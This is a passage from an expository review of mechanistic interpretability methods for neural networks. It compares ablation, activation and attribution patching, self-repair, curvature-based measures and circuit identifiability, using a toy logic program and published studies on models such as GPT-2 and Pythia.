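|---|---|---|
| Adding up the effects of single lesions | 0.011 | 0.011 |
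| Learning from single and pair lesions | 0.541 | 0.016 |

The score of 0.011 is no better than chance, since three pairs in 276 is 0.011. This is expected, because a method that adds up single effects predicts an interaction of zero for every pair and so can't rank them. Pair lesions helped greatly with redundancy, and the model got the sign of the interaction right for 58 of the 60 redundant pairs. The experiment doesn't show why the model failed on synergy, where its small advantage could easily be chance and it got the sign right in only 18% of cases.

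Adding up single effects predicted the damage from untested pairs with an average error of 0.004, compared with 0.027 for the model that learned from pairs, because most pairs barely interacted. On the pairs that Tomaszewski had deliberately held back, the error was 0.054 for adding up single effects and 0.028 for the model that learned from pairs. A method can therefore predict the effects of most lesions very well and still miss every duplicate.

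In a second experiment, Tomaszewski raised the number of pair lesions from 4 to 56, which cut the prediction error by more than half. Choosing pairs by similarity and single-lesion damage worked no better than choosing them at random. These networks had 24 components with clearly separate roles, so redundancy may be harder to find in a language model, whose components can each play several roles.

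### Parts that seem to take over

Line 2 of the toy program doesn't change its behavior when we remove line 1. On input 1 1 0, b is 1 whether or not we knock out a. Language models seemed to behave differently. When researchers ablated one component, later components changed their behavior in a way that made up for part of the loss, an effect called *self-repair*.

In 2022, Wang and colleagues found that ablating the name mover heads in GPT-2 Small activated the circuit's backup heads. The ablation also weakened the effect of the two *negative name mover heads*, which make the right name less likely. Wang's team speculated that these heads help the model hedge, which lowers its loss when its prediction is wrong.

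McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar in a larger model, with about 7 billion parameters. They gave it unfinished factual sentences such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" (baseball) and measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's *direct effect* is how much its output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer. Its *ablation effect* is how far that logit falls when they replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt.

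The ablation effect should be at least as large as the direct effect, because ablation removes the direct effect and may also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, it was smaller. In two examples that McGrath and colleagues examined closely, ablating an attention layer made a later one, layer 20, contribute more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one, though they note that the compensation was only partial and sometimes came from only one head.

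The model was trained without *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Dropout would favor networks that develop backups, so its absence made the result more puzzling. Some late MLPs lowered the logit of the preferred answer, and they lowered it less after the ablation.

These studies used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at ordinary text, including a million tokens of the data used to train a model called Pythia-1B. They ablated single heads and defined self-repair as

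self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair on average, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head. For some heads with large direct effects, the size of those effects had no clear relation to the damage from ablating the head.

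Some of the repair came from the final normalization step, which researchers often ignore. Before a transformer turns its residual stream into logits, it divides the stream by a measure of the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides what remains by a smaller number. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, of which the head supplies 0.5, and the divisor shrinks so that everything else grows by 2%. The new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a drop of 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component changed its output.

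Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair. Small sets of MLP neurons also contributed. These neurons normally counteract the output of earlier components, and they do so less when those components are removed. The neurons involved varied from prompt to prompt. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

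### Opposition that has lost its target

A component that opposes another can look like its backup. Suppose one unit adds 10 to the score of the correct answer, and a later unit subtracts 60% of whatever the first one adds, for a total of 4. If we delete the first unit, the later one subtracts nothing, and the total falls by 4 to 0. By Rushing and Nanda's formula, the self-repair is −4 − (−10) = 6. But the later unit hasn't taken over anything, because it follows the same rule before and after the deletion.

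Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of what looks like self-repair works this way. Deleting a component tests it at only one value, so the experimenter has to vary the earlier signal by degrees to find out how later units respond. Their scale, λ, runs from +1, where the signal is intact, through 0, where it is gone, to −1, where it has the value for the opposite answer.

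Suppose a neuron has the value 6 on a true statement and 2 on a false version of it. When the model reads the true statement, λ is +1 at 6, 0 at the midpoint of 4, and −1 at 2. Zero ablation sets the neuron to 0, where λ is −2, so measured from the midpoint it pushes the model twice as far towards "false" as the false statement would. If another pair of statements gives values of 5 and 3, the same ablation is a dose of λ = −4. An experimenter who sets a component to zero on many inputs therefore applies many different doses without choosing them, which may be one reason why self-repair looked so noisy.

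Ahmad and colleagues tested four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Each model had to say whether a factual statement was true or false. The experiment worked as follows:

1. Take a true statement and a false one that differ only in the fact they assert, and keep the pair if the model judges both correctly.
2. Identify the *core*, the one or two neurons that carry the verdict. In each model these accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the answer.
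3. Set the core to a chosen dose λ and let the rest of the model run.
4. In that altered run, replace a later unit's value with the one it takes on the partner statement, whose core has received the same dose. The unit's contribution, E, is how much this reduces the model's preference for the correct verdict.

They found that a later unit's contribution roughly follows a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

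The first term, own, is what the unit contributes when the core's signal is gone. The slope, γ, measures how strongly the unit responds to that signal. Ahmad's group call a unit with a negative slope a *counterweight* and one with a positive slope a *relay*. In our small example, the later unit has own = 0 and γ = −6, so it contributes −6 when the signal is intact and nothing when the signal is gone.

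They tested 81 later units, each a single neuron or another fixed direction in the weights. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. One counterweight in Gemma opposed the correct verdict when the core was intact, contributing −2.1. Its opposition faded as they lowered the dose, and at the lowest doses it supported the correct verdict, contributing up to +3.9.

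An ablation doesn't change a model's weights, so every later unit follows the same rule for responding to its inputs whether or not the model is damaged. The shape of that rule distinguishes a standby part from a counterweight. A standby part would do nothing until the signal fell below some level and would then switch on, while a counterweight responds in proportion to the signal at every level, including in the intact model.

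To distinguish these, Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and used them to predict the contributions at +½ and −½. The predictions had an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model family, where 1 is a perfect match. This is good evidence against a sudden switch, but, as the group acknowledge, it doesn't prove that the response is exactly linear. Another smooth curve might fit the five doses equally well.

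If the slope is a fixed property of the model, it should be possible to estimate it from the weights without running an experiment. Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely the direction the core writes to matches the direction each later unit reads from. Units with a closer match tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. But the match predicts only a slope's relative steepness, not its sign, and it predicted a unit's contribution in the intact model about as well.

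They also returned to the name task in GPT-2 Small, where they could apply their method to ten of the circuit's heads. Seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. They think the backup behaviour reported for these seven heads was the release of opposition already present in the intact model.

Apart from the check on GPT-2, the evidence comes from one task, with the answer read at a single position in the text. The straight line holds only for doses between −1 and +1, beyond which the response levels off. Ahmad's group chose the later units from the weights, looking for those whose output promotes or suppresses words such as "true", "false" or "wrong". They fixed this list before applying any doses, which guards against picking units that happened to fit. But units chosen this way may not be typical, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is weak evidence about the rest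 of the model.

Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate of 30%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because moving a neuron towards a value it takes on another statement may not shrink the residual stream much, whereas replacing a whole head's output often does.

If the account is right, researchers should be slower to say that one component has taken over from another. In our small example, the interaction is the damage from removing both units minus the sum of the damage from removing each alone. This is 4 − (4 − 6) = +6, so the pair looks redundant. Removing only the later unit distinguishes this pair from duplicates, because the score rises from 4 to 10, whereas removing only a duplicate, such as line 2 of the toy program, changes nothing.

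Even this check can fail. If a counterweight also supports the correct answer by another route, the two effects may cancel in the intact model, and removing it will change nothing either. Some of the units that Ahmad's group tested were inert in this way until the group changed the dose. The account also doesn't imply that every backup is a counterweight. In the toy program, b never works against a, so losing a releases nothing.

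### Sufficient when patched, unnecessary when ablated

Parts that share a job can also make activation patching and ablation disagree, even if nothing repairs the damage. Line 1 of the toy program was sufficient for an output of 1 but not necessary. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that the same thing can happen in a simple model of a neural network, where several parts each add a number to a score whose sign determines the answer.

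Suppose there are two parts. On input A each contributes 1, so the score is 2 and the answer is yes. On input B each contributes −½, so the score is −1 and the answer is no. We can now intervene on one part while the network runs on B:

| Intervention on B | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | −½ − ½ = −1 | no |
| Patch one part with its value from A | 1 − ½ = ½ | yes |
| Ablate one part | 0 − ½ = −½ | no |

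Patching either part changes the answer, so each is sufficient, but neither is necessary, because the answer stays at no when either one is ablated. Ablating one part on A doesn't help either, since it only lowers the score from 2 to 1.

Patching and ablation measure different quantities. If α is a part's value and β is the weight it has in the score, patching changes the score by β(α on A − α on B) and ablation changes it by −β(α on B). Patching therefore measures how much the part's value differs between the two inputs, while ablation measures how far its value on B is from zero, and the size of one effect doesn't limit the size of the other. Khemais shows that examples like this exist for any number of parts from two upwards, but the theorem doesn't establish how common they are.

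It also depends on strong assumptions: that the parts belong to a single block whose output feeds directly into the decision, that the score is a plain sum, and that deleting one part leaves the others unchanged. In a transformer, the input to each layer's MLP typically includes the output of that layer's attention heads, so ablating a head changes the MLP's output too. Khemais derives a correction for this case, but only within one layer.

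Khemais tested whether the disagreement occurs in trained networks, using small transformers that had learned to look up a value by its key. The prompt contained either the key itself or a coded stand-in, and a marker indicated which. In one network, patching the output of the first layer's MLP changed the answer in 85% of test pairs, but ablating the weights that feed that output still left 57% of the answers correct. The methods disagree less sharply here than in the theorem, since the ablation did cause many errors, but a researcher who used only patching would get a very different impression of that MLP from one who used only ablation.

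Removing more of a network can reverse an error instead of making it worse, as happened in another of these networks. Khemais first ablated part of one attention head. The network then treated plain keys as coded ones and gave the wrong answer that follows from this 93% of the time, but it still handled almost all coded keys correctly. When Khemais also ablated part of the MLP in the same layer, the network handled plain keys almost perfectly but took coded ones at face value 98% of the time. The network can therefore recognise plain keys without that part of the head when part of the MLP is also missing, though a researcher who saw only the first ablation might conclude that the head is what lets the network recognise them.

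## Do small changes to a part give the same answer as removing it?

Removing a part is a large change. An investigator can instead change the part slightly and measure the derivative, which is how fast the output changes as the part changes. Derivatives take little compute in a neural network, so researchers often use them to estimate the effect of removing or patching a part.

To take derivatives in the toy program, we need a version of OR that accepts fractions. The expression a + b − ab works, because it gives 0 when a and b are both 0, and 1 when at least one of them is 1. On the input 1 1 0, c is 0, so the output is a + b − ab with a = b = 1. The derivative is 1 − b with respect to a and 1 − a with respect to b. Both are 0, so neither line seems to matter.

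The *mixed second derivative* measures how the effect of a small change in a varies with b. Here it is −1. If we lower both values to 0.9, the output falls to 0.99, and if we lower both to 0, it falls to 0. Second derivatives can therefore detect the redundant pair, which first derivatives miss. The mixed derivative also distinguishes this program from the rival one, where it is 0 because both lines are dead code.

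A nudge can also reveal an effect that a knockout misses. On 0 0 0, a is already 0, so knocking it out changes nothing, but the derivative for a is 1. That derivative is nonzero on six of the eight inputs, the same six where flipping a changes the output. The match is exact because the output is a straight-line function of a when everything else stays fixed. A neural network's output is usually curved, so its slope at one point may be a poor guide to the effect of a larger change.

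### Estimating thousands of patches at once

*Attribution patching* uses gradients to estimate the effects of all the activation patches together, without a separate run for each:

1. Run the model on both inputs and save the activations.
2. Choose a score M, such as the log-probability of the correct word. Use one backward pass, the procedure that computes derivatives during training, to find the gradient of M with respect to every activation.
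3. For each part, multiply the gradient by δ, the change that a patch would make to the part's activation.

Attribution patching estimates the change in the score M as ∇M · δ, where δ is the change the patch makes to M's input. This estimate would be exact if M were linear. Suppose instead that M = a² and that a patch moves a from 1 to 3. The score rises by 8, from 1 to 9, but the slope at a = 1 is 2, so attribution patching predicts a rise of 2 × 2 = 4.

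Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, split the error into two pieces:

true effect − estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to the part's activations. In our example the second derivative is 2, so the first piece is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, which is the amount missing.

Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds, whereas earlier corrections used the curvature of the patched part itself. In three families of models, the curvature through the whole network was 2 to 66 times the part's own, and the two were almost uncorrelated (correlation 0.04). Correcting with a neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%.

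They also propose a warning score, |δᵀHδ| / (2|∇M · δ|), which compares the missing piece with the estimate. In our example both are 4, so the score is 1. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were that bad. The score is therefore more useful for choosing which estimates to check than for deciding which to reject.

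On GPT-2 Small's name task, for example, head 4.11 had the seventh-largest effect under activation patching but ranked 27th under attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Keeping only the top 20 heads by attribution patching would have missed it. Its warning score was 1.32. Adding the missing piece moved it up to 12th.

Computing that piece takes one more backward pass and doesn't require the whole Hessian. For large patches, Zhang and Wang divide the change into several steps and correct each one. The table shows the average error for the five parts with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

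| Model and task | Gradient only | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing the right name | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-2, Greater-Than | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing the right name | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, choosing the right name | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

In the last row, the one-step correction more than doubled the error. This can happen when a patch is so large that the curvature changes along the way. For example, if M = a − a² + a³ and a moves from 0 to 1, the true effect is 1, which the gradient at 0 happens to predict exactly. The second derivative at 0 is −2, so the one-step correction subtracts 1 and gives 0. Two steps give 0.75, and five give 0.96.

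Errors are a more serious problem on the factual tasks, where they remained at 32% to 64% after five steps in all five models tested. Integrated Gradients, an older method that averages gradients taken along the path, did no better with ten steps in the three models where Zhang and Wang were able to run it. Both methods should approach the true effect as the number of steps grows, so the response may be too irregular to estimate accurately with five or ten steps. For these tasks, researchers should still patch the most important parts directly.

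Even a perfect correction would give lines 1 and 2 of the toy program a score of 0 on the input 1 1 0. It uses the second derivative for one part at a time, which is 0 for both a and b. This correctly estimates the effect of patching either line to 0, but it misses the redundancy, as the patch does, because both methods change only one line at a time. The mixed derivative would reveal the redundancy, but it would have to be checked for every pair of parts.

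### Moving the weights instead of the activations

A researcher can also nudge a network's weights. After training, the average loss is usually near a minimum, so its slope is close to zero in every direction. The directions differ in how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values.

The *local learning coefficient*, an effective count of the parameter directions that the behaviour pins down, summarises this. Researchers estimate it by letting the weights wander near their trained values:

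1. Start from the trained weights, w*.
2. Take many small steps. Each step follows the slope of the loss downhill, adds random noise and pulls the weights back towards w*.
3. Record the loss at each step.
4. Subtract the loss at w* from the average, and multiply the result by nβ, a number that sets how strongly the sampler favours low loss.

The usual sampler is *stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*, which estimates the slope from a small batch of data at each step. To see why the result works as a count, suppose the loss is a perfect bowl. A direction with curvature μ then contributes

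½ × nβμ / (nβμ + γ)

where γ is the strength of the pull towards w*. With nβ = 100 and γ = 1, a direction with curvature 1 contributes 0.495, one with curvature 0.01 contributes 0.25, and a flat one contributes nothing. So each steep direction adds about a half. To study one attention head, researchers let only that head's weights move.

The number of directions that the data constrain may not indicate how much removing a part changes the output. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives an example in which the output is a noisy number with average sθ, and training has set the weight θ to 1. The learning coefficient is ½ for any value of s, because the data constrain one direction. But removing the weight by setting θ to 0 changes the output distribution by s²/2, which is 0.005 if s is 0.1 and 50 if s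 is 10.

A part can also be sensitive to small changes even when removing it has no effect. If a part writes only a word's position, replacing its output with the average for that position changes nothing, much like resampling in the tiny transformer that Miller's group studied. But small changes to the part's weights would change what it writes, so its learning coefficient is positive. Ji and colleagues suggest that local measurements could find such parts, which a researcher could then test on more varied inputs.

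### Finding things that respond together

The same wandering weights can show which inputs depend on the same mechanisms. If weight changes that hurt one input also tend to hurt another, the network probably handles the two in related ways. *The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) measured this with the covariance between the losses on each pair of inputs. The paper used a small transformer trained on addition and division with remainders, with a separate vocabulary for each task. Covariances between the two tasks clustered around zero, while those within a task were much larger. This fits the network using separate mechanisms for the two tasks, but Adam and colleagues had no independent account of how it worked.

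*Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced *susceptibilities*, an idea borrowed from physics, to group parts instead of inputs. A physicist can apply a weak magnetic field to a material and measure how its magnetisation responds. For a neural network, the field corresponds to a slight shift in the training data, such as a little more computer code. The response is the change in a part's local loss, which is the average rise in the overall loss as that part's weights wander. The part's learning coefficient is this average multiplied by a constant, so a susceptibility is roughly the rate at which the coefficient changes as the data shift.

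Nobody has to retrain the network on the shifted data. Baker and colleagues prove that the susceptibility, χ, is

χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

where φ is the rise in overall loss when the part's weights move, and ΔL is the loss on the shifted data minus the loss on the original data. Both come from weights sampled on the original data. The shift can be as small as making one word more common in one context.

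Suppose that three settings of a head's weights raise the overall loss by 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and the loss on one particular word by 0, 0.3 and 0.6. Then ΔL, the word's increase minus the overall increase, is 0, 0.2 and 0.4. Its covariance with the overall loss is about 0.013, so χ is about −0.013. Damaging the head raises the loss on this word more than the overall loss, so the head probably helps to predict the word. If the word's loss had fallen by 0.3 and 0.6 instead, χ would have been about +0.027, which suggests that the head normally makes the word less likely. In practice, Baker and colleagues first subtract each head's average susceptibility.

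They applied this to a transformer whose circuits earlier work had studied. It had 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads in two layers. They sampled 20,000 words or pieces of words from each of several kinds of text and computed every head's susceptibility to each one. Then they analyzed each layer separately with principal component analysis, which looks for the few patterns that explain most of the variation.

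The main pattern was nearly the same for every head and seemed to reflect where words begin and end. It explained 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. The next pattern separated the five heads of the known induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences, from the other eleven. This separation appeared in all four training runs examined. A third pattern partly matched the heads that earlier ablations had linked to closing brackets.

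The induction result is good evidence that small weight changes carry information about how heads work together. But it came from a pattern that explained only 1.8% of the variation in the first layer and 0.4% in the second, and Baker and colleagues could recognise the circuit because they already knew it. In an unfamiliar network, it would be harder to decide which small patterns to investigate.

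Baker and colleagues also compared the susceptibilities of two heads with how much removing each head changed the loss on individual words, and found a negligible correlation. So the two methods can group heads the same way even when their scores for particular words are unrelated. They take the low correlation as a sign that susceptibilities add new information, but it also means that a susceptibility can't be read as an estimate of what removing a head would do.

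In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) went on to study Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. They gathered 780,000 words and symbols in context, looked for clusters to which the model's parts responded similarly, and found 510. An opening bracket in f(x) fell into a different cluster from one that labels a multiple-choice option, as in (a), while different variable names after a multiplication sign shared a cluster.

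About half of the clusters (259) matched a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to break a model's activations into simpler pieces. The features came from a larger model in the same family, Pythia-70M. The match suggests that both methods pick up real regularities, but these could be regularities in the text that any competent language model would respond to, so the match doesn't show that the smaller model has a separate mechanism for each one.

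To test whether the shape of the loss mattered, Gordon and colleagues also replaced the sampler with plain Gaussian noise, which moves the weights at random without regard to the loss.

| Measure | Sampler guided by the loss | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters found | 510 | 288 |
| Average cluster size | 976 | 567 |
| Variation explained by the largest pattern | 71% | 87% |

With plain noise, the model's parts responded more alike, and the clusters no longer separated opening from closing quotation marks, so following the loss made a difference. But the noise could move the weights as far in directions where the loss rises steeply as in flat ones, so less noise might have worked better. Plain noise also still produced more than half as many clusters as following the loss did, so clusters alone don't show that the shape of the loss produced them.

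### Comparing curvature with a known circuit

Ji and colleagues compared small changes and removals most directly. They studied Pythia-1B, which has 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 MLPs), at 154 points during its training. The task was to close nested brackets such as ( [ ] ), where the correct closing bracket depends on the most recently opened bracket that is still open.

They first found a circuit of 26 components using ablations, path patching and other standard methods. Its five stages encode the current bracket, update a record of the open brackets, read off the type needed, turn it into a closing bracket and shape the final prediction. Deleting the directions that hold the record from the components that write it cut accuracy on closing brackets from 61.4% to 14.8%. Deleting random sets of the same size left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%.

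The usual sampler failed to measure how sharply the predictions changed around each component's trained weights. It moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the results no longer described the neighbourhood of the trained model. When the pull towards the trained weights was made strong enough to preserve the predictions, the samples reflected only that pull, not the loss.

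This is a problem for other studies that rely on the same kind of sampler. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes choosing settings mainly from a plot of the loss, which should rise and then level off. A level plot shows that the sampler has settled, but the network may now be making different predictions. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of these settings is poorly understood. The failure in Pythia-1B doesn't prove that the samplers in smaller models also went too far, but researchers should check the predictions as well as the loss.

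Ji and colleagues avoided the problem by moving one component at a time and defining a region in which the predictions barely change. Inside that region, the loss was nearly quadratic, so the estimated learning coefficient depended almost entirely on ordinary curvature. They measured this curvature with the *Fisher information matrix*, the Hessian of the change in the model's predictions. The matrix's *trace* adds up the curvature in all directions.

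For each component, they compared how the Fisher trace and the effect of removing the component changed from one training checkpoint to the next. They used a partial rank correlation, controlling for the model's overall loss, the size of its weights and the stage of training. The median correlation across the 144 components was 0.51, and the correlation was positive for 97% of them.

Most of this was a trend across the whole model. Each component's trace had a correlation of 0.50 with the median removal effect across all components, almost as high as with its own removal effect. The correlation was also nearly as strong for the 118 components outside the circuit (0.49) as for the 26 inside it (0.56). A researcher could use the Fisher trace to see roughly when causal effects are changing during training, but not to pick out the circuit. The functions assigned to the five stages also came from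 interventions, and the trace does not show what a component computes.

A more specific measure did much better. Ji and colleagues scaled each component's output slightly up and down and measured the curvature along that one line. Changes in this curvature had a correlation of 0.97 with changes in the removal effect, and only 0.12 with the model-wide trend. Once they controlled for this curvature, the Fisher trace had almost no remaining relation to removal (0.07). The close match makes sense because zero ablation continues the same scaling until the output reaches 0. Small changes can therefore track removal very closely if they move the component in the same direction, whereas the trace also counts many directions that have little to do with removal. But a rank correlation shows only that the two measures rise and fall together, so measuring the size of the removal effect still requires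 removing the component.

Changes in the count of constrained directions had a correlation of 0.47 with the removal effect for components outside the circuit, but only 0.09 for those inside. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component's influence grows mainly along directions that the data already constrain. Similarly, raising s in their earlier example makes removal more harmful without increasing the count.

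Here too, the heads were redundant. Removing all eight heads in the first layer does far more damage than removing each one separately does in total, because they can compensate for one another. The sum of their Fisher traces tracked the sum of the separate removal effects (0.71) but not the effect of removing them together (0.03). Ji and colleagues use a + b − ab to show why measurements of single parts can miss this redundancy. At a = b = 1, each value on its own has a learning coefficient of 0, because changing it alone never affects the output, but the pair has a coefficient of ½.

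For pairs of components, they therefore used a curvature measure based on the mixed second derivative. They compared it with what remained of the joint-ablation effect after subtracting the separate effects and the prediction of a simpler, linear version of the model. Across 43 pairs from the circuit, the median correlation over training was between 0.14 and 0.16 on three sets of inputs, compared with 0.05 for 43 control pairs. The difference appeared on all three sets, so pairwise curvature seems to carry some information about interactions. The correlations are low, though, so it might help researchers choose which pairs to remove together, but it can't replace removing them.

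All these results come from one model and an artificial task. At the end of training, ranking the 144 components by estimated learning coefficient gave much the same order as ranking them by the effect of removal, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation was only 0.16 on brackets in natural text, where Ji and colleagues had not traced a circuit.

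## Can perturbation results single out one internal structure?

Knocking out single lines of the toy program didn't show whether lines 1 and 2 back each other up or do nothing at all. But sometimes a single knockout is enough to tell two programs apart. Suppose line 2 copies a instead of computing the AND again:

```
(1) a = x1 AND x2
(2) b = a
(3) c = x3
(4) out = (a OR b) XOR c
```

Every output is the same as before. But if we set a to 0 right after line 1 runs, line 2 copies the 0, and the output changes on inputs 1 1 0 and 1 1 1. The same knockout changes nothing in the original program.

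Now suppose we can't reach a and b separately and can only overwrite the combined value (a OR b) inside line 4.

| Perturbation | Original program: outputs changed | Copying program: outputs changed |
|---|---|---|
| a set to 0 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| b set to 0 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| c set to 0 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| (a OR b) set to 0 | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| (a OR b) set to 1 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

Only the first row separates the programs. Overwriting the combined value can never separate them, because both programs compute the same combined value for any given input and use it in the same way. If we can overwrite `a` only after line 2 has run, the programs also respond alike, because `b` already holds its copy.

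A structure is *identifiable* if the permitted experiments could distinguish it from every rival. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up reveal no difference, but a magnet does. Explanations that the permitted experiments can't distinguish form an *equivalence class*.

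A new experiment often shrinks this class without reducing it to one member. For example, if we change line 4 of the copying program to a XOR c, b becomes dead code. Setting a, b and c to 0 in turn then changes 2, 0 and 4 outputs, the same numbers as in the copying program. Setting b to 1 distinguishes the two programs, because it changes 6 outputs in the copying program and none in the new one. We would then have to look for other programs that still fit the results.

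The class also depends on how we divide the program into parts, and a neural network has no obvious divisions.

### Thousands of explanations for a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the usual standards for explaining a network leave only one explanation. They used networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations instead of searching for a good one. Their first example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute the XOR of two bits.

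They counted explanations in two ways. The first starts with the network:

1. List every circuit and run each one alone, with everything outside it removed. Keep the circuits that get every answer right.
2. Label each neuron in a surviving circuit with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose values are consistent with the neuron's activations.

The second approach starts with an algorithm, written as a formula of logic gates. XOR has many such formulas. One is (x1 OR x2) AND NOT (x1 AND x2), and another is (x1 AND NOT x2) OR (x2 AND NOT x1). For each formula tested, the group searched for neurons that could represent its intermediate values, then swapped those values between inputs to see whether the network's output changed as the formula predicted.

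The first method found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 536 consistent sets of labels each, for a total of 45,543 explanations. For the second method, Méloux and colleagues tested only two formulas by hand, and both fitted the network perfectly. The two formulas had 159 perfect placements in total, even after the group discarded those contained in a larger one.

One circuit can have many labellings because a neuron's activation can take more than two values. Suppose a neuron adds two input bits, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if we count both 1 and 2 as "on", and AND if we count only 2. We can rule out one of these readings only if it leaves no consistent way to label the later neurons.

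When the two hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first method and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. These medians exclude networks for which the search found no explanation. The first method's counts are too low because the group skipped the larger circuits. No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and under 2% had exactly one placement of an algorithm.

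These figures show that the standards are too weak to pick out one explanation, not that a network has 45,543 mechanisms. A circuit passed the first method if it gave the right answers alone, which tests whether it is sufficient but not whether the whole network works that way. With missing lines held at 0, the toy program has three perfect circuits by this standard: all four lines; lines 1, 3 and 4; and lines 2, 3 and 4. The completeness test that Wang's team used would reject the last two, which are fragments of the first.

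A stricter standard would therefore rule out some of the rival explanations, though nobody knows how many. Preferring the simplest explanation is less promising. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their networks, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an explanation in favor of an entirely different one.

The number of explanations also fell when the group trained a single network to compute more logic gates at once, going from one gate to four, with no clear change beyond four. The extra gates probably left the network with less spare capacity to duplicate any one computation.

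It is harder to say what happens in large networks. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network, with 784 inputs and two layers of 128 neurons, to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They found 3,209 valid circuits, but they could list circuits only in the last few layers, which had three neurons each. The problem therefore persists with real images, though they examined only a tiny part of the network.

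### Different circuits, apparently the same computation

In larger models, researchers can't list every circuit, but they can run a search several times and compare the results. Bayat Makou and colleagues did this for five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence. For example, the right answer after A B C D … A B C is D.

The group kept the task the same but varied how common the words were in the models' training data. They made four sets of prompts, from fairly rare words to very common ones, and a fifth that mixed the four according to their natural frequency. They searched for a circuit three times in each condition, with new prompts each time, which gave 75 circuits.

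Circuits from different conditions shared fewer connections than circuits from the same condition, which might suggest that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms. To test this, Bayat Makou's group started with the *core*, the connections that appeared in the circuits of all five conditions. They then added the connections found in only one condition and measured the gain in accuracy on that condition and on the others.

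| Model | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Gain on own condition | Gain on other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 79.5% | 76.3% | 12.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Pythia-160M | 58.9% | 55.7% | 30.4 points | 28.2 points |
| Pythia-410M | 44.6% | 43.0% | 45.0 points | 43.4 points |
| Pythia-1B | 47.8% | 46.5% | 51.3 points | 48.5 points |
| Pythia-1.4B | 38.5% | 36.6% | 75.6 points | 73.3 points |

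Overlap is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the total number of distinct connections across both. In the largest model, two searches under the same condition had an overlap below 40%, so most of the difference between circuits is unrelated to word frequency. The added connections improved accuracy on other words almost as much as on the words they came from. Adding equal numbers of random connections raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points.

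The small advantage on a circuit's own condition was statistically reliable. It largely vanished when the group replaced the missing connections' signals with zeros instead of the borrowed values used in the main test, so they attribute the advantage to those borrowed values. But the three larger models performed close to chance with zeros, which left little accuracy to compare.

Connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions are better evidence for a shared mechanism. In the four larger models, they closed at least 99% of the gap between the strict core's accuracy and a full circuit's. The strict core alone reached only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in the largest model. This would make sense if the model has several interchangeable routes and each search keeps a different selection of them. Observation-based slicing did the same with the toy program, keeping line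 1 or line 2 depending on where it started.

The group also swapped activations between prompts with rare and common words, and in the four larger models the output followed the swapped activations at least 94% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because the swap replaced everything the model held at the position where it predicts the next word. If those activations already contained the answer, the swap would transfer it regardless of how the model had computed it.

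The size of the parts also changed these results. A researcher can run a circuit with only its selected connections or with every connection that leaves a selected component. Including every such connection raised the core's accuracy by 22 points in the smallest model and by 85 in the largest, so it could make a core that had lost most of its function look almost complete.

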